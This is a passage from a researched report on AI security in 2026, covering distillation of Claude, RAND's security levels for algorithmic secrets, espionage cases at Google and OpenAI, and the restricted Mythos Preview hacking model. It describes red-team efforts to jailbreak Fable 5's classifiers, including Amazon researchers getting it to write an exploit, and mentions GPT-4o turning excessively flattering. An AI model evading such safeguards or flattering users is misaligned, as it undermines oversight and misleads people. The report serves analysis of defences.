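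Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying Claude. It also argues that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes Anthropic's main example, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Anthropic says Zhipu built it by extracting hacking abilities from American models, and a US government centre rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks up to then. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, warning that further training could weaken the protections of a public model such as R1.

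The accused companies have often not responded. DeepSeek had not answered OpenAI's original accusation by the end of January 2025. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot had not publicly responded by the next day (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). China's government has rejected similar accusations and attributes the country's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation. Some industry experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because the two models were released so close together.

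Other critics see hypocrisy in OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek. Authors and media companies have sued OpenAI for training on their work without permission, and Justin Hughes, a law professor at Loyola, called the complaint "deeply ironic". American companies may also distil Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own model.

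### Legitimate and illicit distillation

Toner's testimony explains why a simple ban on distillation would make little sense. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, as Google does to make its Gemini Flash models. Academics distil commercial models for research, and the companies largely accept this as long as the result doesn't compete with their products. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic objected to the Chinese campaigns because their purpose was to build direct competitors, which the companies' terms of service prohibited. The technique is the same, so a company or a court has to look at who is using it, what for, and with whose permission.

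Toner thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but found it unclear from public information how much this had helped them. She thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including other forms of theft and the inventiveness of Chinese engineers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) similarly argues that the simplest explanation for that model's performance is that Z.ai is very good at its work. If so, completely blocking distillation would still leave much of the competition in place.

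She therefore advised Congress against measures aimed only at distillation. Such measures could make American models harder to sell, or take staff away from more important work such as detecting cyberattacks. She preferred steps that would help against several kinds of misuse, and wanted the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies were coordinating their efforts.

### Shared warnings, proposed laws and new defences

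OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun earlier that month to share information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster* calls this the three rivals' first coordinated defence. Such sharing makes it harder for a distiller to move from one provider to the next. But Toner had learned from private conversations that the companies' lawyers were advising them to limit the sharing for fear of breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. She asked the Justice Department to clarify what it would allow.

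The companies' own legal options looked weak. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, doubted in January 2025 that OpenAI had much of a case, even if DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's data. A contract claim would rest on terms of service, which Lemley said AI developers had not really tried to enforce. Toner said trade-secret law might apply if a company used distillation to recreate a competitor's training data.

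In April 2026 two House Republicans introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, the State Department would assess which foreign organisations were extracting the abilities of closed American models, and the government would publish a list of them. Those responsible could face financial sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign organisations named on it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

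A milder House bill that followed in October would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that the agency would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps the field progress. Pat Harrigan, one of the bill's sponsors, estimated that a foreign company could stay six to twelve months behind American companies while spending 5 to 10 per cent as much.

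The executive branch has mostly issued warnings. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged in a joint advisory that six named Chinese companies had made millions of requests to American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). The Treasury secretary had already threatened sanctions in July. But as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). China has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the allegations to hold back Chinese AI.

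Technical defences have moved faster than the law. On 12 October Anthropic announced that, because of new safeguards, distillers were extracting 90 to 99 per cent less of Claude's reasoning, as The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and added software that looks for signs of extraction. It estimated that this software wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate uses.

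Anthropic's measures against copying also burden honest customers. *Preserved thinking*, its help page for software developers, sets new limits on how they may handle the encrypted record of Claude's reasoning, and some developers have had to change their programs. Since September, Anthropic has also charged for certain blocked requests, including some from legitimate users, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The company has also given up revenue by turning away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, the small chunks of text for which it bills customers.

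Anthropic calculated the reduction itself, and the figure may omit extraction it did not detect. The figure also covers only Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic still sells Claude's final answers. Zhou reports that Anthropic urged other American providers to adopt similar defences, since distillers could otherwise move to less protected services. Anthropic acknowledged that it does not know how long its safeguards will withstand new methods of distillation.

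## Research secrets inside AI companies

As far as anyone has shown, DeepSeek worked out how to train a reasoning model without help from anyone inside OpenAI. Other rivals may prefer to hire the people who know such a method, hack their computers or eavesdrop on their meetings. A July 2026 RAND study of algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describes what a company would have to do to stop them. The strictest measures would put researchers in isolated buildings and restrict their travel. People who follow the industry closely disagree about whether AI companies have secrets valuable enough to justify measures this strict.

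### What an insight is and why it is hard to guard

The study defines an algorithmic insight as any new technique or know-how that materially improves an AI system, excluding model weights, raw data and anything already public. One example is DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to use a fixed amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers had been training models that were too large on too little text, and DeepMind found that a smaller model trained on more text did better for the same compute. People call this result the Chinchilla scaling laws, after the model DeepMind used to demonstrate it.

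Another example is low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to retrain an existing model. Suppose one layer is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. Instead of adjusting all million weights, a developer can train two narrow grids, of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which contain only 16,000 numbers in total. Multiplying the two grids gives a correction for every weight in the layer. Low-rank adaptation helps anyone who can download an open-weight model, while the Chinchilla result mainly helps companies that can afford large training runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that cheap methods of this kind may need particular attention, since a small team could use them to make a public model more capable.

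A company can keep model weights on a few well-guarded servers. RAND's earlier report on protecting weights, from 2024, bars storing them on laptops at the second of its five security levels. That rule wouldn't work for insights, because engineers need them to do their jobs. Insights end up in code, chat messages, slides, whiteboards and people's memories, and can be stolen from any of these.

Insights also differ in how much the finished product reveals. OpenAI revealed that a model could learn to reason at length when it announced o1, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. Some insights are useful for only a few weeks before others find them or something better replaces them.

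### How RAND studied the threat

RAND consulted twenty experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who sent in their answers. It also interviewed eight experts individually. Participants judged which attacks were feasible for attackers of different strengths and how well defences would work. RAND then compared the two sets of ratings and adjusted its proposed security levels where the defences looked too weak or too strong.

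The results are therefore informed opinions, not a count of actual thefts. The panel also knew much more about security and espionage than about AI. The study lists only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the panel was better placed to judge the threats than how much the defences would slow researchers down.

The study describes 44 ways to steal an insight, in nine categories. Four categories are ordinary computer attacks: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login details, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are AI-specific attacks, spying through people, unusual access to data or networks (including surveillance), physical break-ins, and attacks through suppliers. RAND took 38 of the 44 from its report on weights. Five of the six new ones depend on what people see, hear, say or remember, such as the risk from former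 employees.

The experts rated human channels as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including an amateur with a budget of 1,000 dollars. Many of these leaks come from the company's own mistakes, which helps explain the rating. An employee may talk too freely at a conference, or a company may forget to close a former employee's account. Better software can do little to stop employees from talking.

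### The five security levels

RAND matches each level to a class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 also meets the requirements of levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Resources RAND assumes | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic computer security |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
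| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff and files |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, no personal devices in secure areas, travel rules |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work |

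Even at level 5, RAND says only that a company could plausibly claim to stop most such operations. It thinks many leading developers may already meet levels 1 and 2 and could probably start on level 3 now. Levels 4 and 5 might take years to prepare and need government help.

### A working day at levels 2, 3 and 5

The study illustrates compartmentalization with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data at an AI company. Another team has a recipe for training models with much less compute than competitors need, and Chen wants to know how well it works with different mixtures of data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

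At level 2 her day is fairly normal. She can work from home on an encrypted company-managed laptop, but she may not send sensitive results by text message or personal email. She asks her manager about the recipe, and the manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of the part she needs. Only good judgment and custom stop the team leader from sending more.

At level 3, each compartment has a codeword and its own non-disclosure agreement. Dr. Chen can use only company devices for research, cannot plug in a USB stick without an exception, and must lock away her notes when she leaves her desk. Software learns her usual habits and alerts the security staff if she departs from them. The owner of the recipe's compartment must approve her request. A researcher from that compartment then writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel. Because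 no one has sent anything between these two compartments before, the system raises an alert.

At level 5, Dr. Chen works in a shielded building whose network is cut off from the outside world, and she leaves her phone at the entrance. She doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators who are not allowed to see technical content pass on her question. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people together carry it on a storage device to a handover point. She cannot discuss her work outside the building, and guards may search her bag when she leaves. She needs permission for some trips and may have to live on site.

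The study gives no figure for how much time all this would take. According to the study, levels 1 and 2 would add little burden, level 3 would impose noticeable constraints, and levels 4 and 5 would require a fundamentally different way of working. Its experts mostly agreed that strict security is expensive and that it is necessary against strong states, but they disagreed about whether it is worth the expense for a particular company.

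AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, and Dr. Chen can't ask for a result she doesn't know exists. This is probably a bigger problem than waiting for a summary. Similarly, the German army's secrecy apparently kept Bothe from learning directly that boron had spoiled his graphite measurement. Compartments also make AI tools less useful. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code could reveal one team's secrets to another, so the company would have to restrict what the assistant can read. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an article by Delaney and Acharya (2025), adds that strict security could put off talented recruits who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

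### The Google files and the OpenAI recorder

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent almost a year from May 2022 copying confidential files to his personal cloud account. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that let thousands of processors work together as one supercomputer. At his trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages of this material, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. They said that while he was copying the files, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up, and that he later founded another. They also said he had an intern use his Google badge so that he seemed to be in the office when he was in China.

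In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he ruled the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that doing so would benefit the Chinese government.

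On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the trade-secret thefts. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese organisations with ties to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). He was appealing against his conviction at the time, MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

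Ding's case supports RAND's emphasis on insiders. His job already gave him access, so he didn't need to break in. Level 3 is the first level meant to stop someone like him, because it adds monitoring for unusual file transfers. Two years after the copying ended, Google described the security of its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2 of RAND's earlier scale for weights, according to Delaney and Acharya. The legal process was also slow, with the jury reaching its verdict more than two and a half years after Ding's last upload, and punishment cannot remove a secret from the minds of people who have already learned it.

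The second case has not yet gone to trial. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Federal authorities arrested an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. OpenAI fired him but said it had no sign he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. He is charged with eavesdropping, not with stealing trade secrets, and has pleaded not guilty.

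In a court filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September on Alfozan's computer. Many contained discussions of "what may be trade secrets". Prosecutors also said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government (The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*).

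The next day, a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report, also quotes his lawyer, who said in the request for release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets.

Whoever planted it, the recorder is an example of surveillance from inside a building, one of six threats RAND had added to its list two months earlier. An audio recorder can't be used to steal a terabyte of weights, but it could easily capture someone explaining a training method. It is unclear whether this one did. Prosecutors said the meetings concerned OpenAI's partnerships and capabilities, among other things, so the recorder may have captured business details rather than algorithmic insights.

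In at least one earlier case, an outsider did learn about research methods. Delaney and Acharya report that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. Protecting the weights alone would have done little to prevent this, even though the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government and may have been working without a state's resources.

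### When employees change jobs

Most of the know-how that leaves an AI company probably does so legally, in the memories of people who change jobs. RAND points out that former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret. A company can take back their laptops, close their accounts and remind them of their agreements, all of which RAND includes at level 2, but it cannot make them forget what they learned, at any security level. Compartments help by limiting what each person knows.

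Companies can sue when a departing employee takes more than what they remember. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over an iPhone engineer, Chang Liu, who had left for OpenAI's new hardware division. Fortune (2026) reported Apple's claims that he never returned a company laptop and that a friend at Apple kept sharing internal information. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Apple also accuses OpenAI of using recruitment as a form of espionage. The allegations were untested when Apple filed the suit, and they concern devices, not AI training methods.

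The evidence in Apple's complaint includes a missing laptop, and the evidence in Ding's prosecution includes a record of uploads. It is much harder to prove that an engineer has reused an idea from memory, especially if the new employer might have discovered it anyway. Trade-secret law therefore protects files better than it protects the short, simple ideas that RAND considers hardest to guard.

How much it matters when researchers change companies depends on who the know-how is being kept from. A company that wants to keep it from competitors loses its advantage when a researcher joins one of them. A government that mainly wants to keep it from China may not mind a move between two American companies, although each move increases the number of people who could pass it on.

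### How much do the companies have to hide?

The best-known argument for much stricter secrecy is Situational Awareness, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. He thought American laboratories were on course to be years ahead of China in algorithms, but were leaking the secrets behind that lead through weak security and gossip at parties. He wanted them to protect algorithmic secrets immediately, even before they could protect model weights against a foreign state, because researchers were already developing the methods behind the next generation of AI.

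He estimated the secrets' value from the pace of progress, assuming that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. A two-year lead would then give the same advantage as having ten times as many chips, and a four-year lead the same as having 100 times as many.

Aschenbrenner's remedies resemble RAND's levels 4 and 5. Researchers would work in secure government-style facilities, undergo vetting and constant monitoring, and have much less freedom to leave. He believed this was practical because only dozens of people at a company need the key details of a given breakthrough, although thousands could see the most important secrets at the time. He also pointed to trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep their strategies secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour. He argued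 that the measures would be worthwhile even if they slowed research by 10 per cent, since keeping most of a lead is better than having a rival steal all of it.

Buck Shlegeris, who in 2019 persuaded Leahy to keep his copy of GPT-2 private and now works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, takes a very different view. In *How useful is the information you get*, he estimates that joining a leading AI company would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He doubts that the companies have "that much secret sauce", mainly because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data.

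He gives a few exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning model by November 2023 and kept it secret until it released o1 ten months later. But he has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method.

The value of secrecy depends on the length of the lead it protects. If a leak saves a rival only 2.5 months, then at Aschenbrenner's rate of progress it is worth about 27 per cent more compute, not ten times as much. A 10 per cent slowdown sets a company back 2.4 months over two years. That is a small loss if it protects a two-year lead, but it would use up almost all of a 2.5-month lead.

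Shlegeris's figure estimates how much inside information would help a well-connected outsider who wants to make AI safer, so it cannot settle the matter. He could ignore details such as the exact mixture of training data, which might save a competitor a lot of money. He also says he isn't very sure of the estimate, though it is close to the median answer of the company employees he asked. The similar quality of open and closed models is weaker evidence than it looks because, as he acknowledges, distillation lets developers catch up without discovering the same algorithms.

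Shlegeris's essay also partly supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about gossip. He learns about one AI company from friends at another, and researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like important commercial secrets. Perhaps the companies have few lasting secrets partly because they guard them badly. In that case, stricter secrecy rules could lengthen a company's lead, though they would not stop independent rediscovery.

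Shlegeris expects that a company whose AI systems greatly speed up its own research could pull ahead and feel less pressure to release its models. Outsiders would then know much less when the information mattered most.

### What secrecy hides from the public

Delaney and Acharya think this gap is already dangerous. Companies test and use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. The public, lawmakers and outside auditors can't see what risks these models pose. As the models get better at AI research, a company gains more by keeping them to itself.

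Outsiders can also notice mistakes that a company's own staff miss. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a May 2025 article in Transformer, mentions an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company's tests did not catch the problem, but outside experts might have caught it. The article also criticises Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety test results.

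Compartments could make such oversight harder even inside a company. An employee who sees only one part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous, and would have less to report. RAND's level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers, but level 4 adds surveillance of employees' communications and reviews of what they publish, which could discourage them from speaking up.

Many critics therefore want companies to disclose risks while keeping their methods private. Transformer's article recommends publishing the results of capability tests, forecasts of coming risks and descriptions of safeguards, with either legal protection for whistleblowers or independent audits to keep the companies honest. Delaney and Acharya would require companies to tell the US government about their most capable internal models, how they use them and how they protect them. They also want stronger security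 against theft, which they consider compatible with this disclosure. According to Shlegeris, a California law, SB 53, already requires developers to report to the state's emergency office every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

A company can report that its model would help a novice make a biological weapon without explaining how it trained the model. But even just stating what a model can do may help competitors, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably did. Reporting confidentially to a government office reduces this problem but increases the number of people who could leak the information.

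Companies also can't easily disclose risks without disclosing methods. Shlegeris says the most important thing outsiders don't know is how companies train their models to behave safely. For example, he would like to know whether training puts indirect pressure on what a model writes in its chain of thought, since that affects how far anyone can rely on the chain of thought to reveal the model's intentions. Nobody can check this without learning a good deal about the training method. A company could show the method to auditors under the same rules its employees follow, but the public would then have to trust the auditors' conclusions without seeing the evidence.

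## Claude Mythos Preview, a model for vetted users only

RAND's study of algorithmic insights deals with protecting the methods for building a model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model it had already built, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use the model, to repair their own programs. OpenAI had tried vetted access on a tiny scale with GPT-2, whose dangers were mostly hypothetical, but Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in software that runs much of the internet.

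### Why Anthropic withheld it

To break into a computer, an attacker usually needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program, and an exploit, which is a way of using that flaw to do something the program shouldn't allow. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic told the developers, who had repaired both by the time of the announcement.

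Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, limiting only hacking research would not have prevented them, and other companies would get the same abilities as they improved their own coding models.

Anthropic worried most about the model's skill with exploits. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two new academic tests. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. At the hardest level, a model has to make that part of the browser run any code an attacker chooses. Mythos Preview did this for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did it with the same tools, though one did it twice with its own private software. ExploitGym gives a model two hours to attack each of 898 repaired flaws. Mythos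 Preview succeeded with the intended flaw in 157 cases, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded in 15.

Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, although ExploitBench's makers checked the results. The ExploitGym trials ran without some of the protections that real systems have. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concluded from its own simulated attacks that Mythos Preview could exploit weakly defended systems, but it had not yet tested the model against networks with active monitoring and staff who respond to intrusions.

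### A head start for defenders

Anthropic expected other companies to have such a model before long. It wanted the makers of important software to find and fix its flaws before attackers had a similar tool, and called this effort Project Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, calls the approach "differential access".

The plan resembles responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw usually gives the maker about 90 days to fix it. An attacker who gets an equally good model a year later will find fewer flaws to exploit, but only if developers can write fixes quickly and users install them.

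Access to the strongest version changed several times in 2026:

| Date | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | existing users, who could switch to a new version, Mythos 5 |
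| 12 June | no customers, for Mythos 5, after an order from the US government |
| 26 June | a small set of US organisations, for Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security |
| 6 October | security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |

The first partners agreed to use the model for defence and to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of text they sent the model and $125 per million tokens it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers.

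The June group added more organisations from power, water, healthcare and communications, which had few members in the first group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools eventually. Vetting so many applicants is much more work than choosing 50 well-known companies, and each new user is another possible source of a leak.

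### Two leaks

Anthropic accidentally revealed the model's existence on 26 March, twelve days before it meant to. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that close to 3,000 unpublished files for the company's blog were publicly searchable. The software behind the blog makes uploaded files public unless someone changes a setting, and Anthropic blamed "human error". One of the files, a draft announcement, described the model as far ahead of any other at hacking and set out the plan to give defenders early access.

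Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the files did not involve its AI systems, core infrastructure or customer data. Competitors could learn from the files that such a model was possible, but very little about how to build one. They would have learned the same thing from the official announcement less than two weeks later, so the leak probably did little harm.

In the second leak, a few people in a private group on the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group was reportedly still using the model two weeks later, though not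 for cyberattacks.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Tech Brew (2026) reported in its headline that the Discord group had the model before CISA, the American agency that helps organisations defend against hackers.

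David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also thought China must already have gained access, though he offered no direct evidence. The Discord group needed little more than a contractor's access and a good guess, so it ranks near the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers.

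Still, nobody has reported that the group obtained the weights. The group was able to send the model questions, but Anthropic could stop that by closing the route it had used. Stability AI could not cut off access this way after the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022.

### The public version and the government's order

Anthropic itself loosened the limit in June. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position, since less than three months earlier it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards.

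Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable's extra safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. When they flag one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, even though it had set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for many different tasks, and found none. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

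If the safeguards work, the public has most of the model's abilities, but only vetted users have its full hacking skill. Access is still limited, but the limit now depends on automated screening of each request as well as on a list of approved customers, and anyone can try to get around the screening.

Researchers at Amazon partly succeeded within days, prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would shut off both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos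 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had dropped its rule on exporting model weights a year earlier, but this order restricted who could use a model that stayed on American servers.

Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument against the order. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a clear process set out in law. It also trained a new classifier that stopped Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but blocked routine programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

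In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers could use the less restricted model through Claude Security and that other companies' security tools would soon include it. In October, the company opened its three levels of access, and security teams apply for the level that fits their work. By then, Anthropic vetted users through a regular application process instead of inviting a few dozen organisations.

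### How special the model was

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier described the project as a fantastic publicity move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure skill with exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

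Epoch AI also explains why many people thought the two models were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Several tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

The model's advantage in finding vulnerabilities is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record rose to about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But these organisations were also searching much harder than before, partly with Anthropic's free credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them.

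There is some evidence that defenders could have found such flaws with other AI tools. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a huge program, but having many defenders search could make up for some of that difference. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the project's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

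However, other partners found that the model raised few false alarms, which saves a lot of work. It can also often confirm that a suspected flaw is real by building a working exploit. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that wide access to them would probably force developers to fix flaws much faster.

This suggests the access limit mostly withheld skill with exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders without an invitation could already do much of the searching for vulnerabilities with public models. It also means Glasswing's results partly reflect the money and attention behind it, and a similar campaign with older models might have achieved much.

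### How long the head start lasted

By 11 June, two months after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the early version of Mythos Preview, but not the version partners were using. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, other leading models would reach its level around November 2026, with a confidence interval of July 2026 to May 2027. Anthropic predicted in early June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

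Open-weight models matter more for misuse, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it. Estimates of how far they lag behind the best closed models vary widely. Epoch AI puts the average at three months on its general index of ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a range of 6 to 18 months. Counting from 7 April 2026, these figures imply very different dates for an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview:

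| Estimate | Lag | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 3 months on average | July 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months | August to October 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |
| Interconnects | 6–18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 |

None of these estimates is specific to hacking. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in exploits, so the earliest date in the table is probably too early for that skill.

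More direct evidence comes from a 29 October report, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, on GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model whose hacking skill Anthropic blamed on distillation. Given fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, the model produced working exploits for six releases of the browser. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. For this kind of attack, defenders' head start over users of open-weight models had lasted less than seven months. The result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview overall, since it started from fixes that pointed to the flaws.

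### What defenders did with the time

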